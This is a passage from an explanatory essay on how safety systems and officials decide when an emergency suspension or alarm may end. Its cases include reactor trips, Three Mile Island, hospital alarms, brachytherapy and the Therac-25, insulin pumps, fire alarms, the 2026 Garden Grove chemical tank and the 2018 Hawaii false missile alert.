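US reactors handle this conflict by switching off most of the equipment's own trips when an emergency signal arrives. According to NRC's *Issue 110*, as many as nine trips on an emergency diesel may then sound an alarm instead of stopping it. A few that prevent quick destruction, such as those for low oil pressure and overspeed, stay active. NRC staff considered leaving all the trips active and relying on operators to reset the equipment. They estimated the chance of core damage after an emergency actuation at 1.4 in 10,000 under the existing practice. It rose to 1.9 in 10,000 if the extra trips doubled the rate at which equipment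 stopped running, and to 3.4 if they multiplied that rate by five. The staff chose these multipliers to show the direction of the effect and thought the real increase would be much smaller. They kept the existing practice because most such trips are spurious.

The staff also worried that people might not be able to reach a reset safely during an accident, but concluded that the resets needed in an emergency were either accessible or automatic. For example, a high-pressure injection pump that trips on low voltage resets and restarts by itself once the diesel generator is supplying power. This exception to the manual reset is justified because low voltage is weak evidence of a fault in the pump, and the reactor may need the pump before someone can reset it.

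Restoring power can also move equipment that should not move. For NRC's *Issue 160*, staff searched a database of more than 35,000 event reports and found 198 in which pumps or valves had operated spuriously around the time power was lost and restored. The return of power itself set off the equipment in only eight of them. In one of these, a valve opened during a shutdown, and in another, safety injection partly started. None of the eight came close to a serious accident, and in six the systems had worked as designed but the test or maintenance procedures were wrong.

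The search missed the three events that had prompted the question, probably because they began with excessive voltage instead of a power cut, so there may have been more related events than it found. The case for a redesign was still weak, and NRC dropped the issue. A redesign would have cost about $46 million and spared the public an estimated 4,230 person-rem of radiation (the total dose across everyone exposed), while the workers making and inspecting the changes would have received about 7,100 person-rem.

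### Three Mile Island

The protections described so far depend on the operator pressing the right button at the right time. At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the feedwater that carries heat away from the reactor's cooling loop. Pressure in the loop rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor tripped within 12 seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. The light on the control panel showed only that the valve had been commanded to close, so the operators had a false indication that it was closed while the reactor was losing water.

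The chronology in NRC's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days later, shows what happened next.

| Time after the start | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 min | Low pressure automatically starts high-pressure injection, which pumps water into the loop |
| 4½ min | Operators stop one injection pump |
| 6 min | Water in the loop begins to boil |
| 10½ min | Operators stop a second injection pump |
| 11–12 min | An injection pump restarts, and the system runs on and off from then on |
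| 1 h 15 min to 1 h 40 min | Operators stop the main coolant pumps |
| 1¾ to 2 h | The core begins to heat up |
| About 2 h 20 min | Operators isolate the stuck relief valve |

The operators cut back the injection because a gauge indicated too much water. The gauge measured the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the loop, with the relief valve at its top. As steam escaped through the valve and bubbles formed elsewhere in the loop, water rose into the pressurizer, and the gauge went off the top of its scale although the reactor was short of water. It may well have measured the level in the tank correctly, but that level no longer showed how much water was around the core.

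A requirement for deliberate human action gave no protection here, because the operators acted deliberately and their evidence supported what they did. A second person looking at the same light and gauge would probably have agreed with them. They had no measurement that could show whether the loop contained water or steam.

The new rules for reactors of this type, made by Babcock & Wilcox, required such a measurement. If low pressure had started the injection automatically, NRC wanted it to continue until one of two conditions was true:

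- Both low-pressure injection pumps were running, each was delivering more than 1,000 gallons a minute, and the situation had been stable for 20 minutes.
- High-pressure injection had been running for 20 minutes, and every temperature reading in the loop's hot and cold pipes was at least 50°F below the boiling point at the existing pressure.

If the operators stopped the injection under the second condition and could not keep the 50-degree margin, they had to restart it. They also had to check pressure and other readings instead of relying on pressurizer level alone.

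The temperature margin works because the boiling point of water depends on its pressure, and water well below that point is liquid whatever the pressurizer gauge shows. Neither condition would have allowed the operators to stop the injection during the accident. When they stopped the first pump, the injection had been running for about two and a half minutes, not 20. Between 20 minutes and an hour into the accident, the loop settled at around 550°F and 1,015 psi. That is the boiling point at that pressure, so the margin was zero, and the operators would have needed readings of 500°F or lower to stop the injection. The low-pressure pumps could not have pushed water in against 1,015 psi.

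These conditions replaced "when the operators think there is enough water" with something another person could check afterward. They still relied on people to follow them, because the bulletin changed procedures and training but did not lock the controls. Britain's regulator, ONR, goes further and says operators should not be able to disable or reduce a working safety system during the first 30 minutes after an event begins, as long as a protection signal still calls for it. People are most likely to make mistakes early on, when they face stress and a flood of alarms and don't yet know what is going on. ONR concedes that the 30 minutes did not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need.

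At Three Mile Island, such a lock would have kept both pumps running for as long as the low-pressure signal lasted, up to 30 minutes. But the relief valve stayed open for more than two hours, and the gauge might have been just as misleading after 30 minutes as after four. A time limit works better when combined with the temperature condition, because the limit gives operators time to work out what is happening and the condition specifies what they should look for.

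Locking operators out of everything would have been worse. Both emergency feedwater lines were shut when the accident began, and water reached the steam generators only after someone opened the valves eight minutes later. The loss through the relief valve also continued until operators isolated it. ONR's guidance lets operators step in during the first 30 minutes if a safety system has failed to work properly.

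## How do medical devices decide when an alarm or a suspension may end?

A furnace can usually stay shut down until someone checks it, but a patient may not be able to wait that long for treatment to resume. Some medical devices therefore end an alarm or restart treatment by themselves, while others require a person to check first.

### An alarm that ends before the nurse arrives

Suppose that at 3:10 a.m. a hospital patient goes into ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers and can keep the heart from pumping properly. The bedside monitor sounds an urgent alarm. Twelve seconds later the rhythm returns to normal by itself, and a nurse reaches the bed at 3:12.

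IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for medical alarms, distinguishes between an alarm condition, such as a dangerous heart rhythm, and the alarm signals, which are the sounds, lights and messages that alert people to it. A non-latching signal stops when the condition ends, while a latching signal continues until someone resets it.

| Design | What the nurse finds at 3:12 |
|---|---|
| Nothing latches, and there is no log | A quiet monitor with normal readings |
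| Nothing latches, but there is a log | The same, plus an entry she will see if she opens the log |
| The message latches | A quiet monitor with a message naming the rhythm |
| The message and the sound latch | The message, and an alarm that is still sounding |

With the first design, the monitor effectively signals that the patient is safe. The abnormal rhythm has stopped, but its cause may remain, and the next episode could last longer. If the nurse was busy with another patient and didn't hear the alarm, she may never learn that the episode happened.

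The standard is meant to make even short alarms noticeable. An alarm sound has to finish its pattern of tones, or half of it for the most urgent alarms, even if the condition has already ended. *Subclause 6.10*, part of the standard's published rationale, gives the example of two premature heartbeats, which are over almost as soon as they begin. Finishing the pattern helps only if someone is close enough to hear it. The shortest events may also get the least sound. On Philips monitors, a long enough run of fast abnormal beats raises a red alarm, while a shorter run raises a yellow one with a brief tone.

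The rationale permits both designs because hospitals use monitors in different ways. A latching sound can be useful if nobody is normally beside the monitor, since it forces someone to come and assess the patient. In an operating room, an anesthetist is always present. If the surgeon briefly leans on the breathing tube, the anesthetist can see what happened, so an alarm that continues afterward isn't useful.

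Alarm noise also reduces safety. If a ward has 100 brief alarms in a shift and each takes half a minute to reset, the nurses spend 50 minutes on resets and may well start switching alarms off. According to *A.1 General guidance*, another part of the rationale, people disable alarm signals mainly because so many are false or unhelpful.

For the patient at 3:10, latching the message but not the sound seems the best compromise, because it leaves evidence for the nurse without adding to the noise. The rationale also suggests a log, either alongside latching or instead of it, but a log is a weaker substitute because a nurse who sees a normal screen has no particular reason to open it.

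A log has the advantage that a reset doesn't erase it. The International Electrotechnical Commission's second amendment to the standard, IEC (2020), makes a log for bedside staff optional, but any such log must record every high- and medium-priority alarm. Staff must not be able to edit or delete entries unless a new patient is admitted or the hospital has a separate log of its own.

### Pausing, acknowledging and resetting

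Manufacturers used to label the button that quiets an alarm "silence", "mute", "suspend" or "inhibit", among other names. *Subclause 6.8* explains that "silence" could mean for two minutes on one device and indefinitely on another, and could apply to one alarm or to all of them. The committee therefore chose four names: "audio paused", "audio off", "alarm paused" and "alarm off". Acknowledging and resetting are separate functions.

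| Function | What it does | When the effect ends |
|---|---|---|
| Audio paused | Stops the sound | After a set time |
| Audio off | Stops the sound | When someone turns it back on |
| Alarm paused | Stops the sound and the visual signals | After a set time |
| Alarm off | Stops the sound and the visual signals | When someone turns them back on |
| Acknowledged | Stops the sound of alarms that are active at that moment | When the condition ends or, in the timed version, after a set time |
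| Alarm reset | Clears latched signals | Not applicable |

When a patient's blood oxygen falls, a nurse can quiet the monitor by pausing all its sound or by acknowledging the oxygen alarm. If his heart rate also becomes dangerous a minute later, the heart alarm is silent if she paused the sound. It still sounds if she acknowledged the oxygen alarm, because acknowledging affects only alarms that were already active.

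If the nurse acknowledges the alarm and is then called away, the monitor may treat a further fall in oxygen as the same alarm condition and stay quiet. A timed acknowledgment would let the alarm sound again after a few minutes. IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2017), a guide for people who write standards for particular devices, includes model wording to prohibit untimed acknowledgment.

When an alarm is paused or off, the log may also miss what the alarm would have detected, because the 2020 amendment allows the device to stop processing the signal behind it.

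The committee could not agree on how a reset should work. *Subclause 6.9* describes two "incompatible visions". In the first, only a reset clears a latched signal. The reset also turns any silenced alarms back on, so a user who wants silence has to take a second, deliberate step. Supporters worried that users would otherwise clear a message before finding its cause. In the second, users want a noisy alarm to stop, so silencing it is enough to show that they have noticed it, and a separate reset is unnecessary. Most existing equipment already worked the second way.

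The committee required a reset function but did not specify its form. Either design can work, but a nurse who moves between wards may press "reset" on two monitors and leave one with alarms enabled and the other silenced. The first design is safer for an event that is already over, because the latched message may be the only sign that it happened.

Someone can also silence an alarm without going to help the patient, so the 2020 amendment defines a separate response for alarms sent to phones or pagers. This response, "responsibility accepted", means that someone has taken ownership of the problem. A person can instead reject responsibility, which can send the alarm to someone else. If nobody answers within a set time, the system registers that.

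### The source that stayed in the patient

With an alarm, a premature all-clear leaves the patient without attention. With a radiation machine, it can leave the patient with the radiation.

In one form of brachytherapy, which treats cancer from inside the body, a machine called a remote afterloader pushes a tiny radioactive source on the end of a wire through a catheter. When treatment ends, it pulls the wire back to return the source to a shielded container.

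On November 16, 1992, the Indiana Regional Cancer Center in Indiana, Pennsylvania, used such a machine to treat an 82-year-old woman. The wire broke during the treatment and left the source, a piece of iridium-192, inside her. The console showed that the source was back in its container. A radiation monitor on the wall was signaling an alarm, but the staff assumed the monitor was faulty and let her leave.

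She died on November 21. The county coroner attributed her death to acute radiation exposure and its consequences, according to NRC's *Loss of an Iridium-192 Source and Therapy Misadministration* (1993). By then the source was on its way into the medical waste. On November 27 it set off a radiation monitor at the entrance to a waste facility in Warren, Ohio, as NRC announced at the time. The cancer center reported the loss on December 1. More than 90 people had been exposed to radiation since the treatment.

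The console was presumably tracking the wire, which the machine had pulled back. The wire's position is good evidence of the source's position only while the two are attached. The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island had misled operators in much the same way.

The wall monitor gave a correct reading. It measured radiation directly and independently of the wire and the console, so the staff already had the evidence they needed, but they acted on a conflicting indication that was more reassuring.

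That may have been a reasonable guess about which device was wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a source stays behind in one treatment in 10,000, and that the wall monitor almost always detects this but also gives a false alarm in one treatment in five. When the alarm sounds, then, the chance that the source is still in the patient is only about 1 in 2,000. But the staff had reason to check even if they thought the alarm was probably false, because a check with a handheld detector takes perhaps a minute, and a 1-in-2,000 chance of killing someone is far too high to accept to save that time.

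NRC's *§ 35.604 Surveys of patients and human research subjects* now requires a clinic to survey both the patient and the afterloader with a portable radiation detector before releasing the patient, whether or not an alarm sounds. The survey must confirm that the source has left the patient and returned to its shielded position, and the clinic must keep a record of it.

The portable detector provides independent evidence because its reading doesn't pass through the wire, the motor or the console's software. Staff can also hold it close to the patient, so a source inside her should give an unmistakable reading. The detector could still fail, but the second half of the survey helps with that.

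| Reading at the patient | Reading at the machine | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Slightly above background, as usual | The source is back in its container |
| High | Any | The source may still be in the patient |
| Background | Background | The source is somewhere else, or the detector isn't working |

The last row depends on a working detector picking up a little radiation through the container's shielding, which a clinic can check in advance. A dead detector would read low at both places, which would reveal the fault.

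A missing source can also be outside both the patient and the machine. In January 1992, ten months before the accident, NRC (1992) warned clinics about two cases in which all or part of an iridium source had come off its guide wire. In one of them, a survey of the patient showed only background radiation, and the wire was in the catheter that staff had removed. Checking only the patient would have shown that she was safe to release, but would have missed the radioactive wire loose in the room.

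On December 7, 1992, a wire broke in almost the same way at another center run by the same company, in Pittsburgh. The NRC said the medical staff's fast action had apparently prevented an injury. The Indiana case was already under investigation, so the staff were presumably more alert to a broken wire. The survey rule is useful because it doesn't depend on a recent accident to make people careful.

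### The Therac-25 and the "P" key

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files.

The machine could stop a treatment in two ways. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to their article, describes the difference:

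- After a "treatment suspend", the operator had to reset the whole machine before restarting.
- After a "treatment pause", the operator could press the "P" key, for "proceed", and the treatment continued with the same settings.

The two levels were sensibly meant to separate serious faults from minor ones. If the beam drifts slightly out of adjustment, making the operator set up the whole treatment again keeps the patient waiting on the table and risks new typing mistakes. A one-key exit is appropriate when the fault is harmless and the machine can detect that it is.

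In some of the Therac-25 accidents, a concentrated electron beam reached the patient without the usual scanning to spread it out. The beam was so intense that the chambers measuring the dose saturated and gave a low reading, much like the gas detectors described earlier. The machine could therefore classify a huge overdose as an underdose, pause, and offer the operator a quick way to continue.

In Hamilton, Ontario, on July 26, 1985, a radiation therapy machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose" and "treatment pause". The operator pressed "P", and the same thing happened again. After the fifth pause, the machine suspended the treatment. A technician found nothing wrong with it. The limit on attempts was a useful idea, as it is with a burner or a power line, but here each attempt may have delivered more radiation.

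By then the operators were used to such interruptions. A therapist at another clinic told Leveson and Turner that about 40 dose-rate malfunctions occurred on some days. The messages were often just a number, and pressing "P" almost always worked. An operator who stopped to investigate each one would have treated few patients and almost never found a danger. Operators still had to press the key deliberately, but they no longer checked for danger first.

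The next process for ending a suspension was slower and involved engineers, but it also failed. On March 21, 1986, the machine in Tyler, Texas, paused with the message "Malfunction 54" and indicated a dose far below the prescribed one. The operator pressed "P", and the patient received a second burst. AECL told the clinic that an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical problem. Nobody could find one, so the machine went back into service on April 7 and overdosed another patient four days later.

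The engineers had looked for one particular fault and took its absence to mean the machine was safe to use. Failing to find a cause for an unexplained stop is weak evidence that there isn't one, especially if the search left out the most likely place. AECL's 1983 safety analysis had apparently excluded software errors. The hospital's physicist and the operator eventually found that they could reproduce the message by editing the treatment settings quickly.

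AECL's earlier Therac-20 had some of the same software faults, but nobody was hurt, because its hardware interlocks could block the beam by themselves. After the accidents, AECL added independent hardware protection to the Therac-25. According to Leveson and Turner, every interruption involving the dose-measuring system would also cause a suspend, and operators would have to re-enter all the settings before restarting.

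That change is a good rule for any system with both an easy and a hard way to end a suspension. The machine should require the hard way when the fault involves the instrument that would show how serious it is. Re-entering the settings wouldn't by itself reveal an overdose, though, so the hardware fix was probably more important.

### Insulin pumps that restart by themselves

The strongest medical case for an automatic exit comes from type 1 diabetes. People with the disease need insulin constantly, and many wear a pump that delivers a small background dose under the skin. Too much insulin makes blood glucose fall too low (hypoglycemia), which can cause confusion, seizures and unconsciousness. Too little makes glucose rise, and within hours the blood can become dangerously acidic.

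Some pumps therefore connect to a glucose sensor and suspend insulin when the reading is low. The suspension is safe only for a short time. The pump can sound an alarm, but the user may be asleep or unable to respond because of severe hypoglycemia. If a person had to confirm the restart, the user could go without insulin until morning.

The first insulin pumps with automatic suspension used a timer to end it. They stopped insulin when glucose fell below a set level and, if the user did not respond, resumed after two hours regardless of the sensor reading. *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia* (Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues, 2013) tested this in 247 people with a history of low glucose at night. All of them had a pump and a sensor, and about half, chosen at random, also had the suspend feature for three months.

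People with the feature had 1.5 low-glucose events per week at night, compared with 2.2 for people without it. A standard blood test showed that average glucose over the three months changed about equally in both groups. Four people without the feature had severe hypoglycemia, and nobody with it did. Nobody in either group developed the dangerous acidity. After 1,438 full two-hour suspensions at night, the average sensor reading was about 93 mg/dL, which is normal. But the readings varied widely, so some people's glucose was probably still low when the insulin resumed.

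Restarting insulin while someone's glucose is still low can be the right choice. Insulin from a pump takes time to act, so the restarted dose does little at first. The sensor may also be wrong, and the harm from having no insulin grows every hour. This is the case described earlier in which *W*, the loss from holding too long, starts small and can eventually exceed *H*.

Later pumps predict low glucose and suspend insulin before glucose falls too low. *A Randomized Trial of a Home System to Reduce Nocturnal Hypoglycemia in Type 1 Diabetes* (Maahs, Calhoun and colleagues, 2014) tested an early version with 45 people over 1,912 nights, with the system randomly active or inactive each night.

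| Result | System off | System on |
|---|---|---|
| Nights with a sensor reading of 60 mg/dL or lower | 33% | 21% |
| Mornings with blood glucose above 180 mg/dL | 21% | 27% |
| Mornings with blood glucose above 250 mg/dL | 6% | 6% |

For every 100 nights, the system prevented low glucose on about 12 and added about six mornings with moderately high glucose. That is a good trade for most people, because low glucose at night can be an emergency and a reading of 190 mg/dL at breakfast usually isn't.

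A better restart rule may reduce that drawback. Tandem's Basal-IQ pump resumed insulin as soon as glucose began to rise instead of waiting for it to return to normal. In the PROLOG trial, Forlenza, Li and colleagues (2018) had 103 people use the pump for three weeks with the feature and three weeks without it. Time below 70 mg/dL fell from 3.2% to 2.6%, while average glucose was the same in both periods.

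These trials compared pumps that automatically suspend and resume insulin with pumps that don't suspend it. None compared an automatic restart with a manual one, so the results support automatic suspension and restart only as a combination. The argument for making the restart automatic is based mainly on physiology and on how rarely the suspensions caused serious harm. A trial that left sleeping people without insulin until they pressed a button would be hard to justify.

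Current systems go further and adjust the dose every few minutes, so suspending and resuming are part of ordinary control. *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues, 2025) followed 319 insulin users for 13 weeks. Time in the target glucose range rose from 48% to 64% among those with an automated pump, and from 51% to 52% in the control group. Hypoglycemia was rare in both groups. This is evidence that frequent automatic restarts can be safe in a second, larger group of patients, although 13 weeks is too short to show much about rare failures.

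One such failure is a sensor that wrongly reads low. In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors were doing this. It had received reports of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths possibly linked to the problem. Many users choose their own doses, so these figures don't show what automated pumps did. But a pump that relied on such a sensor would withhold insulin from someone who needed it.

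A limit on the suspension reduces that danger. Basal-IQ could suspend insulin for at most two hours in any two-and-a-half-hour period. If the sensor stuck at "low" all night, the user would still get about a fifth of the normal background dose, while a pump that needed confirmation to resume would give none. A fifth is not enough for long, so the pump also needs an alarm, and the user needs a way to check the sensor, such as a finger-prick blood test.

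### Falling back and returning to automatic control

An insulin pump is an example of closed-loop control, in which a device measures something in the patient and adjusts the treatment itself. Other devices do this with anesthetics, fluids or oxygen. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives nonbinding advice on these devices in *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). It recommends that manufacturers plan a fallback mode for when automatic control can't work safely, for example because a sensor has failed. It also recommends that they consider how the device moves between automatic and manual control, and whether users can tell which mode it is in.

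Stopping treatment is often the wrong fallback. If the pressure sensor comes loose while a pump is delivering a drug that keeps up a patient's blood pressure, cutting off the drug could be fatal. It is usually better for the pump to keep the last reliable rate and call a nurse.

A less obvious hazard is that the dose can jump when automatic control resumes. Many controllers keep increasing the dose while a reading stays below its target. Suppose the loose sensor reads 20 points too low for 30 minutes while the nurse controls the pump by hand. If the controller keeps adding up the error, it accumulates 600 point-minutes. With a setting of 0.01 milliliters per hour for each point-minute, it would add 6 milliliters per hour as soon as someone switched it back on, even if the sensor was working again. The controller should stop adding up errors during the fallback and resume from the nurse's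 last rate.

Two insulin pumps differ in how they return to automatic control after losing sensor data. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which the FDA approved in 2016, gave a fixed, cautious dose for up to 90 minutes when it lost reliable sensor data. It then switched to manual mode, and the user often needed a fingerstick reading to resume automatic control. Tandem's Control-IQ switches to the user's preset dose and resumes automatic control by itself when the sensor readings come back.

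Unlike the return of a signal, the fingerstick provides independent evidence that the sensor is right. But a user who is asleep can't do one, and a user who is tired of doing them may leave the pump in manual mode or stop using it. If the signal was lost only because the user rolled over onto the sensor, it is reasonable for the pump to return to automated mode without a fingerstick. Requiring one is justified if the pump rejected the sensor's readings as implausible.

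## Who declares a fire or a public emergency over?

Most people evacuated from a building or a whole district cannot check for themselves whether the danger has passed. They go back when the alarm stops or somebody tells them to, so a false all-clear can put thousands of people at risk at once.

### Silencing and resetting a fire alarm

When a smoke detector goes off in an office building, the fire alarm panel latches the alarm, so the horns keep sounding and the panel keeps displaying the detector's location even if the detector stops sensing smoke. That can happen while the fire is still burning if someone closes a door, a fan draws the smoke elsewhere, or the fire destroys the detector.

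The fire alarm panel has separate controls for silencing and resetting. Silencing stops the horns so that people can hear one another, but leaves the alarm on the display. Resetting clears the alarm and puts the detectors back into normal monitoring. If there is still smoke at a detector, the alarm soon returns, so a reset is a crude test for smoke there, but not in the next room. A reset can also erase the alarm's location from the display just as firefighters arrive and need it.

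The current (2025) edition of NFPA 72, the American fire alarm code, requires a key, a locked cabinet or similar protection for the control that silences the horns. The horns must sound again if another detector goes off after someone has silenced them. Silencing therefore works much like acknowledging an alarm on a hospital monitor. Someone still has to stay at the doors in case the people outside mistake the silence for an all-clear.

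Fire departments generally want building staff to wait until a crew has investigated before resetting the alarm panel. The crew checks the room where the detector went off, the rooms next to it and the spaces above the ceiling. If water is flowing in the sprinkler pipes, the crew looks for the open sprinkler. If someone pulled a manual alarm, the crew has to find it and restore it by hand, or it will set off the panel again.

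NFPA 72 also lets some buildings with trained staff investigate before the horns sound. Someone must acknowledge the first detector's signal within 15 seconds and then has up to 180 seconds to investigate and reset the panel. If nobody acknowledges it, if the time runs out, or if a second detector goes off, the general alarm sounds automatically. The delay is therefore never more than 195 seconds, and doing nothing leads to an evacuation. But a guard can stop the countdown by resetting the panel without investigating, and the panel cannot detect that.

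Late in the evening of May 4, 1988, security staff at the 62-story First Interstate Bank tower in Los Angeles reset smoke alarms too early during a fire on the 12th floor. According to the U.S. Fire Administration's investigation, after they reset the first alarms from that floor, more detectors went off, including some on higher floors. A maintenance worker took an elevator to the 12th floor to find out why, and died when the doors opened onto the fire. The first calls to the fire department came from people outside the building.

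Contractors were installing sprinklers at the time, which presumably made a false alarm seem likely. That could excuse some doubt about the first alarm, but not about the later ones. Dust from building work often settles, so an alarm that returns after a reset is much stronger evidence of a fire than the first one was. The maintenance worker went to look, as a confirmation gate requires, but taking an elevator was a deadly way to do it. A release protocol has to specify who should check and how they can do it safely.

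### The chemical tank in Garden Grove

On Thursday, May 21, 2026, a tank began venting vapor at a GKN Aerospace aircraft window plant in Garden Grove, Orange County, California. It held 6,000 to 7,000 gallons of methyl methacrylate (MMA), a flammable liquid that hardens into acrylic plastic. The hardening gives off heat, and heat speeds up the hardening, so a warm tank can heat itself until it bursts. A cooling system normally kept the tank at 50°F, but one of its valves had failed, according to Insurance Journal's *California Officials Lift Evacuation Orders for Residents Near Damaged Chemical Tank* (2026).

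| Day | What crews found | Evacuation orders |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, May 21 | Vapor escapes, then stops as water cools the tank | Issued, then lifted |
| Friday, May 22 | Crews cannot secure the tank; a drone measures 77°F | Reissued and widened |
| Saturday, May 23 | The tank's gauge has shown 90°F and the temperature is rising; at night a crew finds a crack | About 50,000 people |
| Sunday, May 24 | More than 100°F inside, about 60°F outside | No change |
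| Monday, May 25 | The pressure has gone; 93°F inside | Cut to about 16,000 people |
| Tuesday, May 26 | About 91°F inside, steady for hours without water | Lifted |

LAist's *All evacuations lifted for residents near Garden Grove chemical tank* reports that officials lifted the first evacuation orders because they thought the situation was under control. Water had cooled the tank enough for its relief valve to close, which stopped the vapor, but the all-clear was false because the reaction inside continued. At about 7 a.m. on Friday, a roommate woke Danny Pham, who lived a couple of blocks from the plant, and told him to leave. That day the incident commander, Craig Covey of the Orange County Fire Authority, said, "This thing is going to fail, and we don't know when," as quoted in Michigan Public's *40,000 people under evacuation orders after chemical tank leak in Southern California* (2026).

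Later on Friday, Covey said that crews were holding the tank's temperature steady, but that was also wrong. ABC7's *Garden Grove chemical tank update* (2026) reports that a drone had measured 77°F, but the tank's own gauge later showed 90°F. On Saturday, Covey said that the temperature was rising by about one degree an hour. If he got that rate by comparing the two readings, it was only a rough guess, because the drone measured the tank's outer surface and the gauge measured the inside.

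The surface temperature was a poor guide to the temperature inside because firefighters were spraying the surface with water. In Chemical Processing's *GKN Aerospace Incident Offers Lessons in Reactive Hazard Management*, the process-safety engineer Trish Kerin explains that the outer layer can cool and act like a shell while the reaction continues in the middle. By Sunday evening, the inside was at least 40 degrees hotter than the outside.

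Nobody knew how much more than 40, because the gauge could not read above 100°F. It would have given the same reading at 101°F as at 150°F, so it could not show whether the temperature was still rising or had begun to fall. Kerin would have liked a second, independent gauge that covered roughly 90 to 150 degrees.

The air monitors worked well throughout, and none detected unsafe levels of pollution. This was good evidence that little or no MMA was reaching the neighborhood, but it showed almost nothing about whether the tank would burst. Ending the evacuation because the air was clean would have sent people home on Saturday, while the tank was still getting hotter.

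A crack that formed by chance in a chemical tank in Orange County, California, let the pressure escape. After a crew spent Sunday night confirming this, the interim fire chief, TJ McGovern, announced that the threat of the worst kind of explosion had been "eliminated". The evacuation orders stayed in place, and a spokesperson later added that a smaller blast was still possible, according to CBS LA's *California firefighters say threat of massive explosion in Orange County chemical tank*. Anyone who saw only the first announcement might have thought it was safe to go home. When one of several hazards has ended, officials should mention the remaining ones in the same sentence.

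Officials reduced the evacuation zone on Monday evening. ABC7's *All evacuation orders lifted, no threat of explosion, fire or leak* (2026) describes a new boundary based on the risk of a fire or a toxic plume, given the weather forecast for the next five days. About 34,000 people could go home.

### Turning off the water

Covey said on Monday that shrinking the zone further would depend on the temperature continuing to fall. Crews used a better test on Tuesday. They turned off the water in the afternoon and watched the gauge while keeping the remaining 16,000 people away. McGovern had said they would need a few hours to find out whether it was safe, according to Voice of OC. The temperature stayed stable for four hours, and officials then lifted the last orders.

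The gauge read about 91°F, one degree higher than the reading that had caused alarm on Saturday. Under a rule such as "let people return below 92°F", people could have returned both times. But unlike on Saturday, the tank was no longer under pressure and no longer needed water to keep its temperature steady.

The test works because of a simple heat balance. Let *g* be the number of degrees per hour that the reaction adds and *r* the number that cooling removes. The temperature then changes at the rate

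*dT*/*dt* = *g* − *r*.

A steady reading shows only that *g* and *r* are equal, and both could be large while the water is running. Once the water is off, the tank loses only a little heat to the air, so a steady reading means the reaction is adding only a little too.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the water removes 5 degrees an hour and the reaction adds 5. The gauge stays steady while the reaction continues. Without the water, and ignoring heat lost to the air, the temperature would rise 20 degrees in four hours. Even a reaction one-tenth as strong would add 2 degrees in that time, enough to read on an ordinary gauge.

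Turning the water off can greatly affect the crews' confidence. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that the reaction is still strong. With the water on, the gauge would stay steady 90% of the time if the reaction were strong and 95% of the time if it weren't, so a steady reading lowers the chance only to about 19%. With the water off, a strong reaction might leave the gauge steady just 2% of the time, so a steady reading would lower the chance to about 0.5%.

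The order also matters. If the temperature had started to rise on Tuesday, firefighters could have turned the water back on with no residents nearby. Sending everyone home while the water was running would have left 16,000 people relying on the hoses to hold back a reaction of unknown strength, which is roughly what happened on Thursday night.

The four-hour test without water could still have missed a continuing reaction. The gauge measured the temperature in one place, and heat from a hot core might have taken more than four hours to reach it. Covey had also said that the temperature was most unstable during daylight. The test ran from the afternoon into the cooler evening, when a weak reaction would have been harder to detect. But the crews had other evidence. They had neutralized the chemicals in two neighboring tanks, and Covey believed that much of the MMA had already hardened. After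 residents went home, the crews kept people at least 300 feet from the tanks, according to 10News, and continued to monitor the temperature.

Firefighters do something similar after an ordinary house fire. They stop spraying and watch for smoke before they leave. The method suits any protection that crews can withdraw a little at a time and quickly restore. It doesn't suit a power line shut off in fire weather, because the only way to withdraw that protection is to energize the line.

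Garden Grove's police chief, Amir El-Farra, and Covey announced the release at a city council meeting on Tuesday evening. "Everyone can return to their homes," El-Farra said. The fire authority's own update listed the hazards separately, which avoided Monday's confusion. The fire authority had also made the decision for neighboring cities. City of Westminster's *Westminster Evacuation Orders Lifted* (2026) relayed the authority's finding that residents could return. Because six cities were involved, separate decisions could have given people on opposite sides of a street different instructions.

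The all-clear did not cover restarting the plant. That decision came months later and depended on a court-approved safety plan with independent monitoring, according to Replogle (2026), in *Garden Grove business plans to resume operations after tank hazmat scare*. (The section on learned AI systems takes up an AI dashboard made for this emergency.)

### The false missile alert in Hawaii

Officials in Garden Grove needed time to find out whether a real danger had passed. In Hawaii on January 13, 2018, staff knew almost immediately that there was no danger, but the public waited 38 minutes for an official correction.

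During a missile drill at a change of shift, an employee of the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent a real alert to phones, televisions and radios across the state, warning that a missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. The broadcast version promised an announcement when the threat had ended, according to the Department of Homeland Security inspector general's *FEMA's Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018), but the Hawaii agency had not prepared one.

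| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:07 a.m. | The alert goes out, and staff start telling callers that it is false |
| 8:12 | Staff cancel the alert, which stops it from reaching more phones |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on Twitter |
| 8:26 | An official calls FEMA, the federal emergency agency, and gets no answer |
| 8:30 | A second call gets through |
| 8:32 | The official logs in to write a correction |
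| 8:45 | The correction reaches phones, televisions and radios |

The cancellation at 8:12 kept the alert from reaching phones that had been off or out of range. It sent no new message to people who had already received the alert, so they could not tell from their phones that it had been canceled.

The inquiries differ about why the agency called FEMA. The state's investigator, Oliveira (2018), found in *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* that the agency mistakenly believed it had to. Agency staff told DHS OIG that they knew they didn't need permission but wanted advice because the first alert had been so serious. Only four minutes passed between the first call to FEMA and the successful one, while writing and sending the correction took another 13 minutes. The lack of a ready-made message therefore probably caused more delay than the call, although doubts about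 what the agency was allowed to send may also account for some of the 14 minutes before the call.

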